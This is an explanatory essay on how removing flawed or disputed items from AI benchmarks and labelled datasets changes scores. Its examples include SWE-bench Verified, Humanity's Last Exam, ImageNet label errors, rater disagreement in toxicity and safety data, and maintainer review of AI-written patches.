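Wang and colleagues had their auditor, an AI agent, imagine giving each task to five experienced developers in the relevant field. A task counts as sound if most of them would know what a correct solution has to do, even if they would struggle to produce one. In principle, this separates hard tasks from unclear ones, but the auditor still has to judge what an expert would understand.

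Suppose a benchmark has 70 ordinary items, 20 hard ones and 10 with wrong answer keys. A model gets 63 of the ordinary items and 8 of the hard ones right, and the grader marks it wrong on all 10 flawed items.

| Items removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 71 of 100 (71%) |
| The 10 flawed items | 71 of 90 (79%) |
| The flawed items and half of the hard ones | 67 of 80 (84%) |
| The flawed items and all of the hard ones | 63 of 70 (90%) |

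The correct score is 79%, measured on the 90 sound items. The benchmark isn't meant to measure how often a model agrees with a wrong answer key, so removing the flawed items loses no relevant cases. Keeping them makes the score eight points too low. A filter that also removes half of the hard items makes it five points too high, and one that also removes all the hard items makes it 11 points too high. Removing flawed items and removing hard items both raise the score, so a rise alone doesn't show that the filter removed the right items.

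### Wrong labels in image datasets

Researchers had long known that training data contain wrong labels, but mostly trusted those in test data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used a model's predictions to flag items whose labels looked unlikely, then showed flagged items to five online workers each. An item counted as an error unless at least three workers confirmed its label. By this method, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the ImageNet validation set, a collection of 50,000 photographs.

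On average, only 51% of the flagged items were errors. The others included a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, correctly labelled as an aeroplane, and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. Deleting everything the software flagged would have removed these unusual but valid images. The software also missed many errors. Experts found problems with 16% of a random sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, most often because two labels fitted the same picture. This would bring the total share of ImageNet photographs with problems to about 20%.

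When Northcutt and colleagues removed or corrected the wrong labels in ImageNet, the ranking of 34 models stayed largely the same. It changed dramatically only when they compared the models on just the images whose labels they had corrected. On those images, the large model NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of images with correctable label errors rose from about 3% to 9%, as it might in a less carefully made dataset.

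Part of the reversal may come from how Northcutt and colleagues found the errors. They used a ResNet-50 model to flag the ImageNet photographs and suggest new labels, which favors models that make similar predictions. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second on the corrected images. The comparison also leaves out 1,488 flagged photographs for which the workers could not settle on a single label, slightly more than the 1,428 whose labels they corrected.

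### An audit of 168 benchmarks

Newer benchmarks can be flawed in more ways. One task in Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, requires an agent to set up a simulated Windows 3.11 computer so that other programs can control its keyboard. The test checks for the control channel at only one file path, and the instructions never mention that path, so most correct solutions fail.

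Wang and colleagues ran their auditor, based on Claude Opus 4.7, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It compared each task's instructions with its files and its answer key or tests, and cost about 60 cents per task. It reported major issues, which make a task almost impossible to solve as graded, in 25.7% of tasks. It reported only minor issues in another 15.1%, which a competent person could overcome with some work, such as figuring out which of several standard approaches the tests expect.

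People reviewed 56 of the auditor's major findings and confirmed 73%, or 91% if partly correct findings count. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the stricter figure runs from about 60% to 83%. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed fixes for some tasks without seeing the audit, and 58% of the auditor's findings matched a problem they had fixed, or 71% with partial matches. These figures are lower bounds on the auditor's precision, because the maintainers had not fixed every flaw. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on tasks the maintainers had left alone and judged eight of them correct. The auditor also missed a third of the problems the maintainers had fixed. Since it both reports some false problems and misses real ones, the true share of flawed tasks could be below or above 25.7%.

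The audit was itself limited to cleanly measurable cases. Wang and colleagues excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective grading, such as those for creative work, because the auditor works by comparing the instructions with a verifiable answer. The 25.7% figure therefore applies only to benchmarks designed to be easy to score.

Removing tasks flagged for major or minor issues raised average scores by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and by 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. The paper's summary gives these gains as percentages rather than percentage points. The table shows the leading system on each benchmark.

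| | All tasks | Without major issues | Without any flagged task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the leading system's gain came from removing tasks with only minor issues. The new scores imply that about 100 of the 500 tasks were removed, and that this system had solved roughly a third of them. The tasks it solved were evidently not impossible, although it may have remembered some solutions from its training data. Someone who wants an agent to handle vague requests may also want to keep tasks where it must work out what the user probably meant.

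For these comparisons, the auditor also read records of agents' attempts and the test results. This extra information seems to help, since reviewers confirmed 92% of a sample of 25 major findings from this version on SWE-bench Verified. But an auditor that knows an agent failed a task may be more likely to flag that task as flawed, and removing failed tasks always raises the score. Wang and colleagues checked for this bias and found that agents had passed many of the flagged tasks. The auditor therefore didn't flag only failed tasks, though it could still be somewhat more likely to flag them.

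Removing every flagged task left the top three systems on SWE-bench Verified in place, but one lower-ranked system rose eight places and another fell eight. Their scores had been two percentage points apart and ended half a point apart in the opposite order. With around 400 tasks left, half a point is two tasks, so the change in rank looks more important than it is.

### More safety tasks are flagged

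The auditor flagged some subjects far more often than others.

| Subject | Tasks with major issues |
|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 13.2% |

If a test suite had 100 safety tasks and 100 mathematics tasks, removing tasks at these rates would leave about 58 and 87. Safety would make up 40% of the suite instead of half. If a model scored 60% on the safety tasks and 90% on the mathematics tasks, whether or not the auditor flagged them, its overall score would rise from 75% to 78% just because the mix had changed. Scoring each subject separately and giving both equal weight would avoid this.

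Some of the roughly four in ten safety tasks with major issues may be repairable. In four of the 22 safety benchmarks, the auditor found major issues in 95% of the tasks it checked, and without those four the overall safety rate falls to 34%. When nearly every task in a benchmark has a problem, the cause is probably a shared instruction or grader, and one repair might fix them all. In SAGE-Eval, another safety benchmark, the auditor reported major issues in only 3% of tasks. About half of the issues in safety benchmarks concerned grading. A mathematics problem usually has a single number as its answer, but Wang and colleagues explain that good answers to safety tasks often have several parts, so the benchmarks rely on AI judges or checklists, which can be unreliable or incomplete.

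The choice of which issues justify removal can matter even more than the subject. DeceptionBench has 150 tasks, 12 with major issues and 83 with minor ones. Removing only the tasks with major issues would leave 138, while removing every flagged task would leave between 55 and 67.

Nobody has measured how often the auditor is right about safety tasks. The reviewers drew their sample from 12 benchmarks, none of them in the safety or medical categories. Audits can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that the software in their own audit of safety benchmarks could read only 44% of one model's answers to a set of questions and had counted the rest as wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could inflate their scores by choosing which flagged tasks to exclude. They therefore published the evidence for each finding, so that others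 could dispute it, instead of a cleaned leaderboard.

### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Repairing a flawed item keeps the subject it was meant to test in the benchmark. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried this with Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. Experts, with some help from AI models, approved 668 questions unchanged. For another 1,143, two teams independently proposed corrections and other experts decided on the final version. One question described a patient with paralysis of a nerve that controls eye movement, and the answer key had the damage in the wrong part of the brain. The remaining 689 questions stayed in the release, labeled "uncertain".

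Scores on the whole benchmark rose by 7 to 10 percentage points according to the paper's summary, but by 7.8 to 11.5 according to its table of results. On questions where the experts had changed the problem or the answer, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Most other questions were unchanged, and the whole-benchmark scores appear to include the uncertain ones. If so, the gains come from correcting flawed questions, not from removing them.

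The published figures support this reading. If only repaired questions affected the scores, a model's gain on the whole benchmark would equal its gain on those questions multiplied by their share of the benchmark. Dividing the whole-benchmark gain by the gain on repaired questions gives a share of 26% for five of the seven models in the table, and 24% and 29% for the other two. A share of about 26% is plausible because many of the 1,143 corrections changed only the ungraded explanation that accompanies an answer.

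With this share, one can also estimate what would have happened if Zhai and colleagues had deleted the repaired questions.

| Model | Original score | After repair | Estimate if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 24% |

Deleting the flawed questions would have raised Gemini's score about as much as repairing them did, but would have raised Grok's less than half as much as repair did, because Grok answered 43% of the repaired questions correctly and, by this estimate, only 24% of the rest. Repaired questions may be easier for models because a wrong answer key is easiest to notice when several models agree on a different answer, and they agree mostly on questions they can solve. Models also helped to propose corrections, so some new keys may favour the answers that models tend to give, although experts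 made the final decisions.

The results do not show how removing the 689 uncertain questions would affect scores. Zhai and colleagues argue that leaving out a question that might be valid "primarily reduces coverage without inducing measurement error". That is true only if models do about as well on the excluded questions as on the others. The uncertain questions are concentrated in physics, engineering and the humanities, partly because the team repaired questions only in fields where it could reliably establish the right answer. Without them, the exam would contain a larger share of mathematics and biology, and a model that is weak in engineering could rise several places in the ranking.

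### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a report and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. The tests come from the developers who solved the original problem, so they sometimes check details that the report doesn't mention. For example, one report described a program that ignored a setting, and to pass, a model had to add a warning in the exact words that the developers had later agreed on.

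OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove such tasks. It hired 93 software developers to rate 1,699 tasks, with three raters for each, and discarded a task if any of the three reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous" but wanted to be confident that the remaining tasks were feasible.

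Removing a task whenever any one of three raters rejects it discards many sound tasks, even if raters seldom make mistakes. Suppose each rater independently rejects 20% of sound tasks. The chance that at least one of the three rejects a given sound task is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If removal required at least two rejections, the chance of losing the task would be 10%. If long, complicated tasks confuse raters so that each rejects 40% of the sound ones, the one-rejection rule removes 78% of them.

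The filter removed a larger share of long tasks than of shorter ones. The raters estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the final 500, although OpenAI had included as many long tasks as possible. These figures imply that about 12% of long tasks remained after the screening, compared with 37% of shorter ones. Long tasks may really have more flaws, since tests of a larger change can check more unstated details. But the raters were not necessarily experts on the projects, so they may also have mistaken some difficult tasks for unclear ones.

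GPT-4o's best score doubled from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI pointed out that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, which a shift towards short tasks could not explain. This is good evidence that the filter removed many impossible tasks, although it may also have kept more of the easier tasks within each group. The filter also removed some solvable tasks. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks that passed the filter, and these made up 31.7% of the total, it must have solved about 8% of the discarded tasks to score 16% overall.

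By early 2026, the best models scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. One test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Another covered three problems, but the task description included only one.

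The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that a model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not examine the other 362 tasks, which are more likely to include tests that accept wrong solutions, because models pass those tests. An audit of failures therefore mostly finds flaws that make scores too low. Even so, it found far more flawed tasks than Wang and colleagues' auditor, which reported major issues in only 21 of the 500 tasks when it read the benchmark without records of agents' attempts.

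OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the option. The Anthropic and Google models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Removing flawed tasks would not have solved this problem, so in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

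It recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less evidence of memorised answers. But Wang and colleagues' auditor reported major issues in 12% of that benchmark's tasks, compared with 4% for SWE-bench Verified, so the replacement may have more flaws of the kind the 2024 screening was meant to remove. Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that work on its own systems. Leaving out the other 16 can change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

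### Finding flawed items from models' answers

Checking thousands of items by hand is expensive, so Land and Bikel looked for suspicious patterns in the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates the chance that a model's answer matches the key:

chance = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

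Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models. The chance of a correct answer is close to c for very weak models and close to d for very strong ones. σ is the same S-shaped function that a probe uses.

If an item is hard but its key is correct, weak models mostly miss it and strong ones mostly get it right, so d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models agree with it less often. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each item with d set to 1 and again with d set to 0, and flagged the item if 0 fitted better. Excluding subjective items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. Among all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. However, GPT-5.4 made these judgments after considering the answers of several strong models,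 so it may share their mistakes.

The method works less well on items that mislead the strongest models. On some questions, weak models guess at random while strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer. A wrong answer key produces the same pattern. Automatically deleting such items would remove the questions that the best models get wrong together, so Land and Bikel recommend using the flags to decide which items people should review first.

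They also had to drop 1,685 items on which every model except the dedicated reward models gave the same answer, since these can't show how answers change with ability. Many concerned safety, and the filters removed 359 items from one set of 1,050 easy safety items. Most of the dropped items were probably fine, because the models agreed with the key, but this method can't detect a mistake that the key and all the models share.

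Flawed items can still be useful after they are identified. One reward model in the study agreed with the wrong label on 78% of flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on data that included the benchmark's labels, or just learned the same superficial rules that produced them. Either would be a reason to doubt its high benchmark score. GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible coding tasks was suspicious in a similar way. Benchmark maintainers could therefore exclude flawed items from the score but keep them as a check for memorised answers.

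### Removing suspect training cases

Researchers also filter training data, and there they can test directly whether filtering helps. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) studies a model that predicts which apps will disappear from Google's app store. Its 870,514 labels record whether an app had gone by a later date, but not why. An app therefore gets the same label whether its developer withdrew it or Google banned it.

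The researchers used three methods to flag apps with suspicious labels. One flagged unusual apps, another flagged apps whose closest neighbours had the opposite label, and the third flagged apps that a simple classifier would have labelled differently. They removed the flagged apps from the training data, retrained the model, and tested it on the same untouched apps each time. Removal never improved performance, and in the main comparison it lowered the AUROC from 0.791 by 0.001 to 0.023. Removing more apps generally lowered it further. The flagged apps evidently contained information that the model needed.

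This doesn't show that the flagged labels were right. The test data came from the same source and probably had the same kinds of wrong labels, so a model that had learned to predict only bans would have lost points for correct predictions. It also isn't a test of benchmark cleaning, where nobody trains on the items in question. But Dobles Montalvan and colleagues took two precautions that also apply to benchmarks. They flagged apps with a different type of model from the one that made the final predictions, because otherwise the filter would have removed exactly the apps that were difficult for the final model. They also kept the evaluation data unchanged. In an earlier version of the study they had not, and reversing the suspicious labels seemed to improve the model slightly, but the gain disappeared once they corrected this.

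## What is lost when items that human raters disagree on are dropped?

Besides items with wrong answer keys, researchers often drop items on which human raters disagree. What they lose depends on whether the raters disagreed because some made mistakes or because the item is ambiguous.

Collecting more ratings makes the majority answer less likely to be a mistake. If each rater independently gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three raters is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority of 25 almost never. But the ratings will still split about 80 to 20 however many people answer, just as they would if a fifth of the population sincerely held the other view. To tell mistakes from opinions, researchers need other evidence, such as whether the answers form separate groups or whether people repeat their answers when asked again.

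### Disagreement that more raters don't remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, looked for separate groups of answers in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "There are more than one dog here" follows from "Three dogs on a sidewalk". They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. Removing unreliable raters and unusable answers left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

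If disagreement were only noise, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer. The researchers fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. But for 20% of them, more than a fifth of the ratings fell into a second group, and such groups generally reappeared in the held-back ratings. People disagreed in one case about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another about whether something must be true if a person confesses to it. The true share of divided pairs may be higher, because the researchers had removed 14 raters whose answers correlated poorly with other people's, and some of them may have held sincere minority views.

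Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In a second experiment, people judged single words, then sentences containing them, then paragraphs, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. They mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not imply "picnicking", but after reading a paragraph about boating on a canal, some decided that it ruled out picnicking, while others still thought picnicking was possible. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could explain some of the extra variance. But carelessness from fatigue would not split people into distinct groups, and the evidence for distinct groups was stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

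A model's uncertainty does not reliably show which items people disagree on. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the probability BERT gave each label with the share of people who chose it, and found that the two differed far more than chance would explain. BERT sometimes gave one label nearly all the probability when people were divided, and spread it across labels when they agreed. To avoid penalising BERT for getting the majority label wrong, the comparison used only the 289 pairs on which the original label, the new majority label and BERT's answer all matched, so the result comes from the clearer pairs.

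Nie and colleagues (2020) collected 100 labels per item for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* For two of their three sets, they chose items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed, so the amount of disagreement in those sets is a poor guide to how much raters disagree on ordinary items. The models of the time were almost perfectly accurate on the items with the most agreement and barely better than chance on those with the least. Dropping the disputed items would therefore have made these models appear to have nearly mastered the task.

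Today's models are much stronger, but researchers still use the dataset to study ambiguity. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), for example, uses it in work on training language models with ambiguous labels. Accuracy is also hard to interpret on ambiguous items. If 45 people choose one label, 35 another and 20 the third, a model that chooses the first label counts as correct, even though 55 of the 100 people chose a different one.

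### Scoring a detector against individual people

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing a classifier with each person's stable opinion instead of the majority label. Their main example was a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Four to ten people had rated each comment as toxic or not.

To separate opinions from slips, they used about 100,000 cases in which someone had rated the same comment twice. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, independently each time, their two ratings differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, people changed their answer 29% of the time, so p is about 0.18. The share of people whose stable opinion is "toxic" is then:

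stable share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment that 60% of raters called toxic, the correction gives about 65%. This removes some of the disagreement, but much of it remains.

The researchers then tested a popular type of toxicity classifier against both kinds of label.

| Measure | Majority labels | Individual stable opinions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Share of "toxic" labels the classifier matched | 82.7% | 49.9% |
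| Share of its "toxic" verdicts that were right | 52.7% | 51.4% |

The paper's summary reports that AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.73, but those figures belong to different classifiers. The best published model scores 0.95 on majority labels, while 0.73 is the score of a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label correctly.

This imaginary classifier matched only 49% of the "toxic" opinions. The other 51% must have come from people who were outvoted, on comments that most raters considered acceptable, so the majority labels leave those opinions out. With a second way of estimating p, the outvoted share was 38%.

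The same correction hardly affected tasks with clearer answers. A perfect predictor of the majority opinion matched 99.7% of individual opinions about which meaning of a word a sentence used, and 91% about what a photograph showed. It matched only 63% of opinions about the credibility of news articles.

A classifier could exceed the AUROC of 0.73 that Gordon and colleagues take to be the ceiling if it ranked comments by the share of people who object to them. Their imaginary classifier rates a comment that 60% of people find toxic the same as one that everybody does. The higher score is also the right one for some purposes. If a website's policy is to remove whatever most people consider toxic, a classifier should be judged on how well it predicts the majority view. The lower score estimates how well the classifier's verdicts match what individual users think.

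Gordon and colleagues also object to dropping disputed items, because users will still post such comments and hold the opinions that the filter removed. They cite a study of about 24,000 tweets that reported 92% agreement between raters, mostly about harmless tweets. A majority of raters considered 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the judgment was unanimous for only 1.3%. Keeping only unanimous items would have removed about three-quarters of the tweets that most raters considered hateful.

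### Whose judgements disappear

People also disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) created the *DICES Dataset* because much earlier safety work had neglected how perceptions of safety vary between populations. One part contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, 173 raters judged these conversations, with an average of 72 responses per question. The raters were balanced by gender and between the United States and India. They said whether the last reply seemed unsafe for any reason, and could answer "unsure". In one conversation, the user says they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One rater might find this cold or manipulative while another sees nothing wrong with it.

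With so many raters, requiring unanimity would leave very few replies. Even if 97% of people would consider a reply safe, the chance that 72 randomly chosen raters all would is only 11%. With three raters, the chance is 91%, so unanimity is a much weaker requirement in a small study. Three raters would also all agree on 28% of replies that split the population 60 to 40, and the study would then treat those replies as clear cases.

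The DICES design lets researchers compare how different groups judge the same reply. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes that the dataset treats differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias. Dropping disputed items hides these differences. Suppose two groups of raters judge 100 replies. They agree that 60 are safe and 20 are unsafe, but only the second group considers the other 20 unsafe. The first group then finds 20% of the replies unsafe and the second 40%. If the disputed replies are dropped, both groups find 25% of the remaining 80 unsafe and seem to agree completely.

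Dropping the 20 disputed replies removes the first group's judgements that they were harmless and, more seriously, every warning that only the second group gave. A chatbot could then produce many more replies like these without changing its measured safety. A majority vote would not help the second group if it supplied fewer of the raters, because its warnings would be outvoted.

Other studies have found differences between groups of raters, though real differences are rarely this neat. Gordon and colleagues cite one in which feminists and antiracism activists labelled hate speech differently from each other and from amateurs. In another study they cite, women agreed with one another about toxicity less than men did, so a rule that keeps only unanimously labelled comments would probably drop more of them if the raters were women.

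### Choosing an AI judge

Developers increasingly use language models to rate other models' answers, and they usually choose these judges by how often their ratings match human labels. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when raters have to choose one label but would accept more than one.

Suppose people consider 20 of 100 replies clearly toxic and 50 clearly harmless, and would accept either label for the other 30. When they have to choose one label, they call all 30 harmless. Judge A also accepts either label for these 30 but picks "toxic" when it has to choose. Judge B accepts only "harmless" for them. Both judges label the clear replies correctly. When everyone has to give a single label, B agrees with people on all 100 replies and A on only 70. But suppose a company wants to block every reply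 that people could reasonably call toxic. If it lets the judges list every label they accept, A flags all 50 such replies and B misses 30. If the company had dropped the disputed replies before the test, both judges would have scored 100%.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models acting as judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard methods selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing all the labels that people and judges would accept. When the models rated whether summaries were fluent, GPT-3.5 Turbo came first on one measure of agreement with single human labels, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge came first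 both ways.

These results depend on an assumption about which other labels raters would have accepted, because the existing datasets recorded only one label per rater. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the missing labels, trying a range of values based on how the AI judges behaved. If people seldom accept a second label, the problem is smaller, and comparing the full spread of single labels works almost as well as asking raters for every label they would accept. Developers can check whether this is true of their raters by collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In the simulations, 100 items worked nearly as well as the whole dataset.

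### More votes can mean less agreement

A researcher who wants reliable labels might keep only the items with the most ratings. This can select the most ambiguous items, as Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) found with *CleanPatrick*, a test of software that searches for errors in image datasets. Medical crowd workers judged whether the diagnosis for each of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions was clearly wrong. The platform collected more votes on images that the workers disagreed about, so the images with many votes were often those on which they had been slow to agree.

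The table shows how well two programs, SelfClean and BHN, detected wrong diagnoses when the researchers required a minimum number of votes.

| Minimum votes | Images kept | AUROC of SelfClean | AUROC of BHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.583 | 0.560 |
| 7 | 78.6% | 0.568 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 39.2% | 0.527 | 0.522 |
| 15 | 1.1% | 0.317 | 0.574 |

Requiring ten votes removed three-fifths of the images and eliminated most of SelfClean's small advantage over guessing. Gröger and colleagues attribute the decline to the ambiguity of the remaining images. At 15 votes, the ranking of the two programs reverses, but the roughly 180 images left are too few for a reliable comparison. The vote requirement makes the software look worse here, even though it seems to select the best-measured items. Keeping only unanimous items would probably make the software look better.

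In other datasets too, clearer items have fewer ratings. Jigsaw collected more ratings for the comments that its raters were least sure about. In a dataset of web pages rated for adult content, unanimous pages had fewer ratings, and Gordon and colleagues dropped every page with fewer than three. They found that a model that perfectly predicted each page's majority rating would agree with 80% of individual ratings on the remaining pages. The figure for the whole dataset is probably higher, because the dropped pages were probably clearer than the rest.

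### When a test needs one answer

Gröger and colleagues restricted their test to clear errors. They told raters not to flag a diagnosis that was unlikely but possible, because they wanted to know whether software could find the mistakes a human inspector would recognise most easily. That purpose is reasonable and matches what the benchmark claims to measure, but raters asked to flag only clear errors may still disagree about which errors are clear. When three dermatologists judged 400 of the images by the same rule, their agreement was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The sample deliberately covered the whole range from clear to doubtful images, so agreement may be higher on typical ones.

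Dropping disputed items is easiest to justify in a regression test, which developers run to check that a new version of a system hasn't broken something that used to work. Suppose a test has 200 items, 20 of them disputed, and a model's answer to each disputed item has an even chance of changing between versions. About ten results will change even if nothing is broken, which could easily hide a fault that affects five clear items. The developers lose little by removing the disputed items, as long as they use the test only to look for changes and don't report the score as a measure of the model's ability.

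Laws and content policies also require a single answer, but that is a weaker reason to drop disputed items. A website has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and it will keep receiving disputed comments even if the test excludes them, so it needs a rule for deciding them. In one dataset of online comments, for example, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. Guerdan and colleagues describe this cutoff as a policy decision, and a site for children might reasonably set it at a fifth. Under such a rule, even a disputed comment has a correct answer, so it can stay in the test.

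## Do automatically graded tasks misstate what AI systems can do?

Before anyone drops flawed or disputed items from a benchmark, its developers have already selected the tasks, mostly choosing ones that a program can grade. Scores on such tasks have overstated how often AI systems produce work that people would accept. They have been a better guide to whether the systems are improving, though not to how fast.

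### What a test can check

Code is easy to grade automatically because a program can run it. According to Epoch AI, the grader for SWE-bench Verified applies a model's patch (its set of changes to the code) and runs two sets of tests. The old code failed the first set, so passing it now indicates that the patch solved the problem. The second set contains tests the old code already passed, and if they still pass, that indicates the patch didn't break anything those tests cover.

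Automated tests check what code does, but not whether other people can work with it. *Research Update* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes the task of writing a function that extracts part of a text and counts each emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The 26 tests mostly compare the function's output with the right answer. For example, the first three characters of "hello" should be "hel". The tests don't check whether the documentation is clear, whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether it follows conventions that the project's developers know but the task description leaves out.

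Developers also often train models with rewards from automatic graders, so METR expects models to be better at tasks that a program can check than at those it can't. Benchmarks made of checkable tasks would then test models on the kind of work they were trained on most.

### Grading the same patches twice

To find out how much the tests miss, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was good enough to merge into the project without changes.

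That result is weaker than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 patches had failed the tests. Of the four that passed, one had an error in its main function, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting problems, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about 6% of the time. The four patches were still useful, since METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task.

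METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with better judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI. To adjust for the maintainers' rejection of some human patches, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would score 50%.

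With this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers turned down some patches only for poor style, but other rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke something else. A more lenient standard made little difference. When METR counted every patch that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models still scored only about half as high as they did under automatic grading.

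The same results look more dramatic when expressed as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an earlier METR paper, defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks. The lower estimate also seems to use the maintainers' unadjusted decisions, so it partly reflects their general strictness.

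METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. A model that leaves out the documentation might add it when asked. The study is therefore strong evidence that test scores overstated what these models delivered in one attempt, but weaker evidence that the scores overstated what the models could do with some guidance. The newest model in the study is from 2025.

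### Messier tasks

Automatic grading also restricts the tasks, because answers must be in a format a program can check, which leaves less room for judgment. In its time-horizon paper, METR measured how far its tasks are from ordinary work by rating them on 16 "messiness" properties, such as whether the situation is novel, whether resources are limited, and whether the work requires real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these properties, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

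Each additional property lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. METR warns that this figure may exaggerate the effect, because its staff picked properties they expected to trouble the models of the time. The trend also can't continue for much messier tasks. A task with 12 properties would have 8.8 more than the average, which would put its success rate 71 points below the prediction. For most tasks that would be below zero, so the relationship must change somewhere beyond the range METR studied.

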